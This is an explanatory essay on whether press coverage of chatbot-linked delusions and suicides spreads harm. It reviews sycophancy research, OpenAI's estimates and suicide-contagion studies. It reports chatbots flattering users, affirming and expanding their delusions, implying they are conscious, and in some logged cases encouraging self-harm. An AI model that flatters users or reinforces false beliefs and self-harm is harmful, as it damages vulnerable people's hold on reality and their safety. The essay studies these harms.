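# Could news coverage of chatbot-linked delusions and suicides spread the harm it reports?

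## Chatbot-linked delusions and deaths, and how the press reported them

Since 2025, newspapers and broadcasters have carried many stories about people who became delusional, or died by suicide, after long conversations with AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. Headlines often call the delusional cases "AI psychosis". Suicide researchers have found that further deaths follow some kinds of reporting on suicide, which raises the question of whether news about the chatbot cases could also lead to more of the harm it describes.

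Readers who are in distress or having thoughts of suicide should contact a local crisis line.

### What happens in the reported cases

Psychosis is a loss of contact with shared reality that involves delusions, hallucinations (perceiving things that are not there) or disordered thought. A delusion is a belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence and that their community does not share. A chatbot-linked delusion is one that began or worsened during heavy chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused it.

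Most accounts begin with ordinary use. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) describe how a person typically starts by using a chatbot for everyday tasks, then gradually drifts into unusual beliefs that the chatbot affirms and expands. They attribute much of this drift to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Training seems to produce sycophancy because companies adjust models towards answers that people rate highly, and raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, accurate or not. A chatbot trained this way will often praise an odd idea and add detail to it. The user then returns with a bolder version, and the cycle repeats. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) call this an "amplification spiral" and add two more factors, the chatbot's mirroring of the user's language and its endless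 supply of personalised content. They offer the spiral as a framework for research, not as an established mechanism.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. A language model labeled the messages using 28 codes, with a sample checked by hand. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbot implied that it was conscious or had feelings in 21.2% of its messages, and attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. Most chatbot messages were sycophantic (the paper gives both "more than 70%" and "more than 80%"). After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they otherwise would, though people already in long exchanges may be more likely to declare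 love. Users voiced suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. The team left out logs without signs of delusion, so these figures describe delusional conversations but don't show how common they are.

Researchers at King's College London found three themes in 17 media-reported cases of chatbot-linked delusions, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*: a revelation about the true nature of reality, a conviction that the AI is sentient or divine, and a romantic or other attachment to it. They saw clear delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thought. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts that users, relatives and friends had sent to the Human Line Project,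 a support group. Clinician raters judged delusions clearly present in 102. Of those, 57% involved grandiose beliefs (of special powers, importance or discoveries), 34% persecutory beliefs, and 46% the belief that the AI was conscious. The chatbot clearly validated the belief in only about half of the 102, but short accounts written months later may well omit the chatbot's replies.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) notes that media cases and untested legal claims are neither representative of users nor causal evidence. Only 7 of the 119 papers in the review dealt mainly with delusions or psychosis. Clinicians do see patients with chatbot-linked delusions or psychosis, and *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the cases at one large medical centre were first episodes of psychosis.

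Another problem, especially for this question, is that the research samples depend a good deal on press coverage. All 17 London cases came from media reports. Moore and colleagues recruited partly through a news feature on chatbot delusions, and journalists referred some of their participants. The Human Line Project opened its web form in August 2025, when the subject was already widely covered in the news. If coverage shapes how people understand and describe what happened to them, it could easily have shaped these accounts before researchers read them.

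### How the label arose

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, suggested in an August 2023 editorial that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to them. Nobody had verified a case at the time. He then began receiving messages from chatbot users and especially from their relatives, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the editorial's monthly views jumped from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, while news coverage was spiking and users were complaining about an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT.

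The phrase "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis, spread over the same summer. In late August The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025), a Washington Post explainer, said posts using the label had gone viral "in recent weeks" and compared it to other internet coinages such as "brain rot" and "doomscrolling". By September people who track new words had noticed it. O'Toole (2025), in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, recorded the term along with an objection printed in Wired. James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, had told the magazine that "psychosis is a misnomer" because the case reports deal almost entirely with delusions. He preferred "AI delusional disorder". Moore and colleagues chose "AI delusions" for much the same reason.

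The timing of the early cases is hard to interpret because it fits several explanations. Among the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 86 gave a date for the start of the harm, and those dates cluster between April and September 2025. The team points to growing chatbot use and to two events in April 2025, OpenAI's admission that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic and the introduction of memory that carried over between chats. The press coverage, which took off in the middle of that period, could also help explain the cluster, as could the survey's opening in August, when episodes from that spring and summer were fresh in people's minds.

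### OpenAI's estimates

The best-known figures on scale come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Au Yeung and colleagues calculate that, with 800 million weekly users, these rates amount to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

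These large numbers are OpenAI's estimates of how many people show certain signs in any one week. They don't measure incidence, which is the number of new cases in a population over a period, or how many people chatbots have made ill. A person who stays unwell for ten weeks and keeps chatting can be counted in all ten, and someone who had been ill for years before opening ChatGPT counts the same as someone who fell ill recently.

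OpenAI's figures also count signs that software detects in text, not confirmed crises. When the signs are this rare, even a good detector makes many mistakes, as OpenAI explains in a footnote. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10 in every 100,000 users are in crisis, and that the detector finds all ten but wrongly flags one in every thousand healthy users. It will flag about 110 people, of whom about 100 are healthy. OpenAI has not published the error rates needed to tell how close its figures come to this example. It warns that the estimates may "change materially" as its methods improve, and nobody outside the company has verified them.

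The weekly share does not show what caused the crises it counts, which is the most serious gap for the question of whether coverage spreads harm. The share could double because people who were already ill started using ChatGPT, or stay flat while chatbot-linked delusions became more common and other crises became less common.

### What the press printed

Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) systematically studied the coverage in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*. They searched Google News in a private browser window, combining terms for chatbots with terms such as "psychosis", "suicide", "self harm" and "AI psychosis", and screened the first 100 results for each query. They included English or French articles from recognised news outlets that described a specific case in which someone's mental health broke down around the time of chatbot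 use. Of 214 articles, 71 qualified, covering 36 separate cases. Two coders read every article and filled in a fixed form. The researchers did not check whether the stories were true, because they were studying the reporting.

The search reached back to November 2022, yet every article that qualified appeared between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026. Chung and colleagues interpret this as a burst of media attention. Coverage must have begun earlier, because the label was already in wide use by August 2025, and a search engine that favours recent stories may account for part of the pattern. The sample also leans towards deaths, because two of the five supplementary queries contained "suicide" and none was designed to find recoveries.

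The main counts follow. The totals differ because the coders could not fill in every field for every article.

| What the coders recorded | Articles | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: death by suicide | 35 | 61 |
| Outcome: psychiatric hospitalisation | 12 | 61 |
| Alarmist headline | 29 | 71 |
| No crisis resources | 53 | 71 |
| Expert quoted | 48 | 71 |
| Alternative explanation acknowledged | 4 | 71 |
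| Lawsuit mentioned | 42 | 45 |
| Call for regulation | 51 | 60 |
| Police or medical documents as main evidence | 1 | 61 |

Deaths dominate the press coverage. The outcome was fatal in 19 of the 21 coded entries about minors and 17 of the 35 about adults. By contrast, of the 90 accounts that relatives, partners and others close to the person sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, 4 described a death by suicide. Neither collection is representative, but newspaper readers will have seen a much higher share of deaths than the support group did.

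The coverage also gives a simpler account of the cause than the evidence allows. In 45 of 61 coded entries, the article attributed the harm mainly to the AI system's behaviour. Reporters often worded causal claims carefully. "Alleged" was the most common causal term, appearing in 33 of the 61 entries, while a plain "caused" appeared in only 5. But only 4 articles acknowledged an alternative explanation, and 38 of the 71 did not say whether the person had a history of mental illness. Three-quarters listed no crisis line or similar help, which journalists should include in any story about suicide under World Health Organization guidelines.

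Lawsuits seem to explain much of this. They appear in 42 of the 45 articles with an entry for legal action, and so in at least 59% of the full sample of 71. Chung and colleagues suggest that litigation gives journalists identifiable people, a structured narrative, a complaint to quote from and often the chat transcripts. But a complaint is one side's argument that the company's product caused the death, and a reporter who works mainly from it will tend to repeat that account unless she looks for others. The press has much less material on families who do not sue and people who recover quietly.

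All of the review's percentages are shares of articles. Its abstract describes the 35 suicide deaths as a share of "cases", but it gives a total of 61 when there were only 36 cases, so the same deaths must have been counted several times. If one death led to a lawsuit and twenty articles, and one hospitalisation got a single article, 95% of the articles would report a death even though only half the cases were fatal. The review therefore cannot show how often chatbot-linked crises end in death, and Chung and colleagues do not claim that it can. It is a better guide to what readers were exposed to, which matters for contagion because people who follow the news do see the same death reported repeatedly.

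Coverage has continued since the last article in the review, and not all of it follows a lawsuit. In CBS News' 2026 story *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, ChatGPT users describe their own delusions.

### What "spreading the harm" can mean

Suppose the number of chatbot-linked cases on record goes up after a wave of stories. At least four different things could have happened.

Incidence may have risen, meaning that more people have fallen ill or died. If exposure to the stories caused the rise, it is media contagion, which is called the Werther effect when it involves suicide.

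The same number of people may have fallen ill, but with different delusions. A man who would have believed that his neighbours were spying on him might instead believe that a chatbot has chosen him for a mission, because stories of that kind were circulating when his illness began. He may also spend his nights typing instead of watching the street.

Alternatively, only the name may have changed. A psychiatrist, relative or reporter may now use "AI psychosis" for an episode that would have been called mania a few years earlier. The new name may still have consequences. Au Yeung and colleagues worry that it could carry stigma and that it implies a cause nobody has proved.

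Finally, there may be a detection effect, with people noticing more of the cases that already existed. A mother who has read about chatbot delusions recognises her son's behaviour and writes to a researcher, or a doctor who has heard the term starts asking new patients how they use AI. Au Yeung and colleagues list better detection as one of the main arguments for recognising the condition, since clinicians could then name a pattern they might otherwise miss.

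These can all happen together, and counting chatbot-linked cases is not enough to separate them. Suicide is a little easier to study, because a death enters the official statistics whatever anyone believes about its cause. But whether it counts as chatbot-linked still depends on whether someone looked at the chat history.

Three views of the coverage follow from this. The first is that it adds cases, because some vulnerable readers take up what they read about, as happens after certain reports of suicide. The second is that it changes only the form and name of distress that would have come anyway. Patients in earlier decades built their delusions around radio, television and the internet, and *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) describes chatbots as continuing this pattern. The third is that coverage prevents more harm than it causes by warning users and their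 families, giving people words for what is happening to them so that they seek help, and pushing companies to make their chatbots safer.

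## The view that coverage causes further cases: what suicide research shows

The view that coverage adds cases draws most of its support from research on suicide. Concern about imitation dates back at least to 1774, when Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a novel whose hero kills himself. Rumours spread across Europe that readers were imitating the hero, and authorities in Italy, Leipzig and Copenhagen banned the book. In 1897 Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, argued that imitation might affect a few people close to the dead person, and might hasten some deaths that would have happened anyway, but could not change a national suicide rate. For decades afterwards, hardly anyone tested this claim.

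### Front-page stories and monthly deaths

In *The influence of suggestion on suicide*, the sociologist Phillips (1974) tested Durkheim's claim against American death counts. He listed the suicides reported on the front page of The New York Times between 1947 and 1967. For each one, he compared the number of suicides nationwide that month, or the following month if the story appeared after the 23rd, with the number expected. The expected number was the average for the same month in the year before and the year after, which removes seasonal swings and any steady trend. For example, two such suicides occurred at the start of November 1965. That month 1,710 Americans died by suicide, compared with 1,639 in November 1964 and 1,665 in November 1966. The average of those two months is 1,652, so 58 more people died than expected.

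Some stories ran in the same month, which left 33 comparisons. Suicides were higher than expected in 26 of them and lower in seven. If the stories had no effect, 26 or more increases would occur by chance only about seven times in 10,000.

Phillips called this the Werther effect and looked for other signs of imitation. Suicides were unusually high in the month a story ran and the month after, but not in the month before. When a story ran in the first half of a month, 98% of the extra suicides fell in that month. When it ran in the second half, more than half of them fell in the next. More publicity also went with more suicides. Stories that never made the front page of the New York Daily News, the country's best-selling paper, preceded an average of 25 extra suicides, and the average rose to 29, 35, 83 and 198 as the number of days on that front page went from one to four. However, the averages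 for two, three and four days are based on only five publicized suicides in total, and the four-day figure is based on one, that of a film star in August 1962.

Most of the people on Phillips's list were not widely known until they died. They included professors, a police officer and a local councillor. This makes his study more relevant to chatbot-linked deaths than most later work, which focuses on celebrities. But suicides rose only slightly on average, by about 2.5% after stories that only the Times put on its front page and by about 3.3% when the Daily News did so too.

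The small rises may disappear under a better analysis. *Imitation and Suicide* (1984) extended the data to 1977 and raised the possibility that economic downturns caused both the headlines and the deaths, since suicide is more common in a downturn and prominent people may also be more likely to kill themselves then. After the analysis accounted for season, unemployment and war, front-page suicides as a whole no longer had a significant link with the national rate. Celebrity suicides still did, but they are the part of Phillips's result least like the chatbot cases.

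### The 2020 meta-analysis

More than 150 studies of media and suicide have appeared since then. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of the better ones. Each study had to count deaths before and after news reports of real suicides, and track them for no more than two months afterward. Thirty-one studies qualified. The main results come from the 20 that the team judged to be at moderate risk of bias, and the team rated none as low-risk.

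| What the press reported | What the studies counted | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Studies | Median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 1.13 | 1.08 to 1.18 | 14 | 28 days |
| The method a celebrity used | Suicides by that method | 1.30 | 1.18 to 1.44 | 11 | 28 days |
| Suicide in general, per extra article | All suicides | 1.002 | 0.997 to 1.008 | 5 | 1 day |

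The risk ratio is the suicide rate after the reports divided by the rate the researchers would otherwise expect, so 1.13 means 13% more suicides. The confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

The bottom row matters most for chatbot cases, because the people in them are rarely famous. It shows no detectable effect. The 13% figure is for celebrity deaths and does not apply to the death of an unknown teenager. But the bottom row measures the effect of one additional article, while the celebrity figure measures the effect of all the press coverage of a death. If 20 more articles than usual appeared in a day and each had the same effect, the ratio for all of them would be 1.002 to the 20th power, or about 1.04. The same calculation at the two ends of the confidence interval gives a range from 6% fewer suicides to 17% more. The result is therefore consistent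 with no effect, but also with a fairly large one when the press covers a case heavily.

There are other reasons not to read it as proof that ordinary reporting is safe. Four of the five studies come from Taiwan and Hong Kong. Most looked only at the following day. They also counted almost any article about suicide, whether it described a death in detail or explained where to get help, so harmful and protective articles could have offset each other. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues conclude that general reporting doesn't appear to be associated with suicide, but that they cannot rule out an association for some types of report.

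### What a 13% rise means in deaths

In a hypothetical country of 100 million people with 1,000 suicides in an ordinary month, a 13% rise after a celebrity's death would mean about 130 additional deaths over the following four weeks, with a confidence interval of 80 to 180. If the story were about someone unknown and the small rises in Phillips's data were real, there would be about 25 to 33 additional deaths.

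An earlier meta-analysis of ten studies of reports on celebrity suicides, cited by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, estimated 2.6 additional suicides per million people in the month after the reports. In the same imaginary country, that would be 260 additional deaths, twice as many as the later estimate gives. The later estimate is better because it draws on more studies and excludes the worst ones. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, a 2021 literature review by Domaradzki, gives the earlier figure as 2.6 per 100,000. This must be a slip, because it would mean 2,600 additional deaths in a country that normally has 1,000 suicides a month.

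Actual counts allow a rough check. Official statistics recorded 1,838 suicides in the United States in August 1962, the month Marilyn Monroe died. That was 197.5, or 12%, more than the 1,640.5 expected under Phillips's method. This was the largest American rise on his list, and it is about the size of the average celebrity effect in the 2020 meta-analysis.

### Why a report might lead to a death

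News reports reach many people who are already at risk. In a 2014 survey cited by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, an estimated 9.4 million American adults, or 4%, had seriously considered suicide in the previous year, and 2.7 million had made a plan. A story could therefore lead to more deaths even if it left nearly every reader unharmed.

One proposed mechanism is identification. Readers may see themselves in the person who died because they share an age, sex or predicament (horizontal identification), or they may look up to the person (vertical identification). The celebrity studies give some support to the vertical kind, with a risk ratio of 1.17 after the suicides of entertainers and 1.08 after those of other celebrities. But most of the studies of entertainers were also studies of a single, very well-known person, so the difference may reflect the amount of publicity.

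Coverage of chatbot-linked deaths could lead to further suicides only through horizontal identification, in which people identify with someone like themselves, at least until coverage makes a name famous. A lonely 16-year-old who talks to a chatbot every night may well recognise himself in a story about another one. The best evidence that an ordinary person's death can raise other people's risk of suicide comes from research on those who knew the person. Hill, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Association of suicidal behavior with exposure to suicide and suicide attempt*, pooled studies of people who had lost a relative, friend or acquaintance to suicide, and found that their odds of dying by suicide were 3.23 times those of people without such a loss. Other factors could also explain this, because relatives share genes and homes, friends choose people like themselves, and bereavement is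 itself a strain. Readers also have a much weaker tie to a stranger in a newspaper, and the team excluded studies of media reports.

Coverage may also spread harm through a second route, knowledge of a method. A detailed report can bring a method to mind for someone who is already thinking of suicide, or make it seem quick or certain. The 30% rise in deaths by the reported method fits this well. Some of those people might otherwise have died by another method, in which case the coverage changed only how they died. But switching between methods can't explain the whole rise, because total suicides rise too. The 30% figure also excludes newly emerging methods, where knowledge might matter most. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues set aside 19 studies of these methods, partly because so few people had used them before the coverage began.

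Reports may also make suicide seem normal or inevitable. Social learning theory holds that people learn ways of dealing with trouble by watching others, and someone who keeps reading that people in despair killed themselves may come to see suicide as a usual response. A story that goes straight from a single cause to a death can make the death seem inevitable, because it leaves out every point at which things might have gone differently. Much of the chatbot coverage is written this way. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than for the other two, since it is hard to separate the effect of making suicide look normal from the effects of a story's prominence and level of detail.

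### Which reports precede more deaths

Studies that lump all suicide stories together can't show whether the content of a story matters. In *Is the narrative the message?*, Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022) sorted 6,367 articles from the Toronto media market between 2011 and 2014. They classed an article as potentially harmful if it described a celebrity's suicide, or if it described anyone else's and mentioned the method. They classed it as potentially protective if it described no suicidal act and offered something positive, such as a message of hope or a source of help. They then used coroner's records to compare suicides in the week before each article with those in the four weeks after it.

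Suicides tended to rise after the 2,882 harmful articles and fall after the 355 protective ones, which is known as the Papageno effect. They hardly changed after the remaining 3,130, a mixed group that included reports of ordinary people's suicides with no method given. More than three-quarters of the harmful articles (2,220) were about people who were not famous. This is probably the most useful result in the literature for the view that chatbot coverage adds deaths, because it suggests that an article about an unknown person's suicide can have an effect when it includes the method.

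The statistics behind it are less solid than the number of articles implies. Toronto had about 14 harmful articles in an average week, and Hawley and colleagues treated each as a separate event even when several appeared on the same day. They therefore counted the same deaths repeatedly, both in the period after one article and in the baseline for the next. Four years of weekly deaths in one city contain far less information than 6,367 independent observations would. The direction of cause is also uncertain. If editors run articles about prevention after a week with unusually many suicides, the number will tend to fall afterwards whatever the articles say.

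A recent Tokyo study of everyday suicide reporting produced more confusing results. *Sex and age differences in the association between routine suicide newspaper reporting* (Emura, Kanata and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,205 articles about 676 suicide incidents in Japan's four largest national newspapers between 2012 and 2019. Only 51 of the incidents involved a famous person. The study compared admissions to one emergency centre for suicide attempts in the week before each article with those in the week beginning on the day it appeared.

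Changes in admissions depended on the method reported, but not significantly on the age, sex or fame of the person who died. This fits poorly with horizontal identification, which predicts, for instance, that young women will respond most to the deaths of young women. It fits better with the idea that information about the method matters. But the changes went in both directions. After reports of one method, admissions of women tended to rise and those of men to fall. Admissions of younger patients rose after reports of rarely mentioned methods and fell after reports of another method. The team suggests that different groups react differently to particular methods. Chance is at least as good an explanation, since the hospital admitted only about three such patients a week and the researchers compared many subgroups.

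American evidence on ordinary reporting is just as uneven. *Are News Reports of Suicide Contagious?* covers four months of local news in six cities in 1993. More people under 25 died by suicide after either television or newspaper reports, and more people over 44 did so after newspaper reports. Fewer people aged 25 to 44 died by suicide after television reports, which the researchers had not expected. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues rated the study at serious risk of bias and left it out of their main results.

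### What fiction adds

Fiction is useful here because it rules out some rival explanations. Nobody has really died, so viewers aren't grieving a shared loss. And film studios don't choose release dates because an economic downturn has raised the suicide rate.

Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, found 12 usable studies, six of suicides and six of attempts. Two of the studies of suicides were at moderate risk of bias, and the other four were at higher risk. Those two both examined the same 2017 Netflix series, about the suicide of a fictional 17-year-old, and counted suicides among young people, one in the United States and the other in Canada. Together they give a risk ratio of 1.18 (confidence interval 1.09 to 1.27). For suicide attempts, the two better studies give a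 ratio of 1.33 (0.84 to 2.09), so the true effect could be a decrease.

The series had features that specialists had warned about. It showed the method explicitly, portrayed asking for help as useless and implied that the death had done some good. It therefore shows what a particularly bad portrayal may do, but is weak evidence about fiction in general. The two studies also share a weakness, because anything else that affected young North Americans in the same months would show up in both.

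Older studies of fictional suicides show how easily such findings can go wrong. Phillips reported that suicides in American soap operas triggered real deaths. *Impact of fictional television suicide stories on U.S. fatalities* (Kessler, 1984) found that Phillips had taken the dates from newspaper summaries and got eight of 13 wrong, which invalidated his comparison of the days before and after. With the correct dates, there was no effect. *The impact of suicide in television movies* (1986) did find an increase in suicide attempts by teenagers in the New York area, from an average of 14 in the two weeks before each of four television films to 22 in the two weeks after. The 2021 review rated that study, too, at serious risk of bias.

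### Whether the reports cause the deaths

Nearly all these studies compare totals for a city or a country, so they show that more people died after a report but not that those people had read it. Researchers can't ask people who died whether a report influenced them, but a few studies have asked patients. Domaradzki reports that after a British television drama showed an act of self-harm, hospital cases of the same kind rose by 17% in a week, and some of the patients told researchers that the programme had influenced them.

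Selective publication is another concern, because researchers may be more likely to write up a study that finds a rise, and journals more likely to accept it. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found signs of this in the celebrity studies, where fewer results than expected showed little or no effect. If such results went unpublished, the 13% estimate is too high. It falls to 10% when the team adds the weaker studies, and also when it keeps only one of three studies about the same entertainer. Neither adjustment corrects for unpublished studies, but they suggest that the finding doesn't depend on a few choices about which studies to include. The results for deaths by the same method showed no clear sign of selective publication.

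Some good studies found no reliable association between news stories and suicide. *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986) reports that 1,666 American teenagers died by suicide in the week after 38 national television stories between 1973 and 1979, compared with an expected 1,555. But when Kessler, Downey and Milavsky (1988) extended the period to 1984 in *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicides*, the association disappeared. Teenage suicides rose after newscasts through 1980 but fell after them from 1981. Kessler, Downey and Stipp (1989), in *Network television news stories about suicide and short-term changes*, used a fuller list of broadcasts and found no reliable association among adults in any of the 12 years. It is hard to see why the effect of imitation would reverse in 1981, so either the first result was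 partly luck or something about the stories or their audience changed.

Tallies of studies don't resolve the disagreement. Domaradzki counts 69 studies that found a rise, 16 that found no effect, nine with mixed results and four that found a protective effect. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues describe an earlier review of 55 studies that found an apparent Werther effect in only 36% of them. Tallies give a small, careless study the same weight as a large, careful one, and their results depend heavily on which studies the reviewer includes. If celebrity stories have an effect and most others have little or none, we would expect mixed findings anyway.

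Grief is the most serious rival explanation for the celebrity results, since fans may despair at a star's death however the papers cover it. Phillips tested this by checking whether suicides rose after the deaths of eight American presidents, as they should if public mourning causes suicide. They rose after five of the deaths and fell after three, which is close to what chance would produce. This counts against grief but doesn't rule it out, because eight months of data is very little and the death of an elderly former president is not much like the suicide of a young star. The Netflix studies are stronger evidence against grief, because the viewers had no real person to mourn.

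Durkheim's other argument, that publicity only hastens deaths that would have happened anyway, has also not been fully ruled out. If it were right, suicides should fall below normal after each rise, because some people who would have died then had already died. Phillips found no such dip in the following months, but he accepted that the stories could still have brought some deaths forward by a longer period.

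Defenders of the causal view rely on several patterns that fit together. Suicides rise after the story, not before it. They seem to rise more when the story gets more publicity, and deaths by the reported method rise most. An economic slump could explain a general rise in suicides, but it would not obviously cause a larger rise in the method a newspaper described the week before. Grief could explain the timing, but not the results for fiction. Together, the patterns make it likely that heavy coverage of a celebrity's suicide causes some deaths. The evidence is much weaker for coverage of suicides by people who were not famous. It comes mainly from the Toronto study and from the part of Phillips's data that did not hold up in the 1984 reanalysis.

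### Chatbot-linked suicides

Much of the chatbot coverage reports suicides, and the suicide research applies directly to that part. A chatbot's role in the story doesn't change what a vulnerable reader learns about the death. If the article describes the method, presents the death as the natural end of the person's troubles, or invites readers in the same situation to identify with the person who died, it has the features that researchers worry about in any suicide story.

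The size of the effect is much less certain. All of the deaths in these studies occurred before ChatGPT existed, and none of the studies tested coverage of chatbot-linked suicides. The celebrity estimate doesn't fit people whose names were unknown until their families sued. The estimate for general reporting fits better, but it averages over all kinds of articles and mostly reflects effects one day later, whereas a lawsuit can keep one death in the news for months. Some chatbot-linked deaths have also become famous, as the front-page suicides in Phillips's study did. A reasonable reading is that coverage of chatbot-linked suicides could add some deaths, most plausibly when it gives the method, and that the rise per story is probably well below 13%.

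Readers in crisis may also learn from chatbot stories that other people have talked about suicide with a chatbot instead of a person. Earlier researchers had no reason to study the effect of this information. Some readers will take it as a warning, but others might turn to a chatbot themselves, and the outcome would then depend on how the chatbot responds. The older research doesn't show which reaction is more common.

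### Halassa's extension to delusions

The suicide research is only an analogy for chatbot-linked delusions. The psychiatrist Michael Halassa gave the clearest version of the argument that coverage causes further cases in his 2025 essay *AI Psychosis?*. He mostly argues that chatbots amplify tendencies people already have, and he objects to headlines that treat the software as a predator. He then adds "another layer", social contagion. He writes that when the press presents chatbots as dangerous, it creates a public narrative that affects how people experience their conversations and how they make sense of their distress afterwards.

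These are separate claims, and only the one about experience implies that coverage causes further cases. Suppose a man has read several stories about chatbots that seemed to wake up or to choose a user for a mission. When his own chatbot gives an odd answer, he may be more likely to see a mind or a message in it and to spend the night asking for more. If he would otherwise have ignored the answer, the coverage helped make him ill. Halassa thinks technology companies also prime people to see minds in their products, by talking about a model's "behavior" and "alignment" as though it were a conscious agent.

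Halassa suggests that some people who are already distressed may unconsciously take on the role of an "AI victim", because it is easier to say that a machine manipulated them than to admit their own vulnerability. This would change only how they explain their distress to a doctor or a reporter.

Halassa offers the contagion argument as a hypothesis, without supporting cases or measurements, so its plausibility depends on how closely delusions resemble suicide. Identification applies fairly easily to delusions, since hundreds of millions of people use the same few chatbots and many will recognise the ordinary way these stories begin. Articles that describe what a person asked and how the chatbot answered are loosely comparable to reports that describe a suicide method, because another user can open the same chatbot and try something similar.

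Delusions differ greatly from suicide, though. Someone considering suicide can act on a report within hours, but people cannot decide to hold a delusion. In many of the reported cases the belief grew over weeks or months of conversation, so even a real effect could appear too late for the four-week window used in most studies of celebrity suicides. Suicide reports also reach millions of people who have already thought about killing themselves, and no one knows how many readers are similarly close to a delusion. Finally, a report of a suicide can make death look like a way out, but a report of a delusion usually makes clear that the belief was false and did great damage, which could deter some readers. Readers who are already losing touch with reality may instead decide that the person in the report was deluded but their own chatbot is telling the truth.

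## The view that coverage changes the form and name of distress, not its frequency

In the contagion argument, Halassa assumes that a news story can help make someone delusional who would otherwise have stayed well. A rival view is that the person would have become delusional anyway, and the story supplied only the delusion's subject and, afterwards, its name.

### Form and content

The rival view relies on the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers's distinction between the form of an experience, which is the kind of experience it is, and its content, which is what it is about. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, give the example of a white mouse, which a person can perceive, remember, imagine or hallucinate. The content is the same each time but the form differs. With delusions, psychiatrists often use "form" for the broad type, such as persecutory or grandiose. A man who stops fearing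 his neighbours and starts fearing a chatbot has therefore kept the form of his delusion and changed its content, although in everyday speech people might well say his illness had taken a new form.

On this view, illness determines the form of a delusion, while its content comes from culture. As the psychologist Paul Meehl pointed out, people who have never heard of Jesuits can't have delusions about them. Someone whose illness makes him feel persecuted will blame something he knows about, and he learns about many such things from the news.

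Psychiatric records from Turkey show that the content of delusions can closely follow public life. For *From collective memory to clinical cases* (2025), Başaran, Gazey and colleagues screened 1,657 inpatient files from 1985 to 2024 at one university hospital and studied 122 patients whose delusions centred on politics. The most common theme was being watched and followed by the state, sometimes through a chip in the body. Other patients believed they were national leaders, or that foreign agents were after them.

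### Machines in delusions since 1810

Delusions have long involved technology. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman et al., 2026) reviews 43 sources, beginning with an 1810 account of James Tilly Matthews, who believed that people were controlling him with an "air loom", a machine that ran on magnetically charged gases. In 1919 Victor Tausk described patients who blamed their thoughts and movements on "influencing machines" that used the most advanced technology of the day. Later delusions featured radio, television and radar, and the first reports of delusions about the internet appeared in the late 1990s.

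Joel and Ian Gold's *The "Truman Show" delusion* (2012) describes five patients who believed that someone was filming their lives and broadcasting them as reality television. All five mentioned *The Truman Show*, the 1998 film in which this happens to the main character. The Golds concluded that the specific content of delusions varies with culture, while the broad categories are stable across time and place.

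In 2003, Stompe and colleagues asked whether new-looking delusions in schizophrenia were "old wine in new bottles". Psychiatrists were then discussing whether a patient who felt that he was a webcam had a new kind of psychosis. Nielsen and Osler apply the phrase to chatbots, arguing that beliefs about a divine mission, a persecutor or a secret romance occurred in psychotic illnesses long before ChatGPT, and that only the object of the belief is new. Carlbring and Andersson reach much the same conclusion in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, though they think a medium that replies may carry more risk than a book or a film.

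Bokhari and colleagues cite several reports of patients who had delusions about the internet though they had never used it or a computer. These patients must have picked up the theme from other people or the media, so a person could presumably develop a delusion about chatbots from news coverage alone.

A change in the content of delusions can easily look like an epidemic. Burns, Nelson and colleagues, in *‘The algorithm is hacked’*, studied 228 adults treated for psychosis in one American outpatient programme between 2016 and 2024. Of the 201 with delusions, 104 had delusions about technology, and the odds of having one rose by about 15% with each year of admission. These figures describe the share of patients whose delusions involved technology, which can rise even if no more people become ill. Someone who counted only the technology delusions would still see a steep increase.

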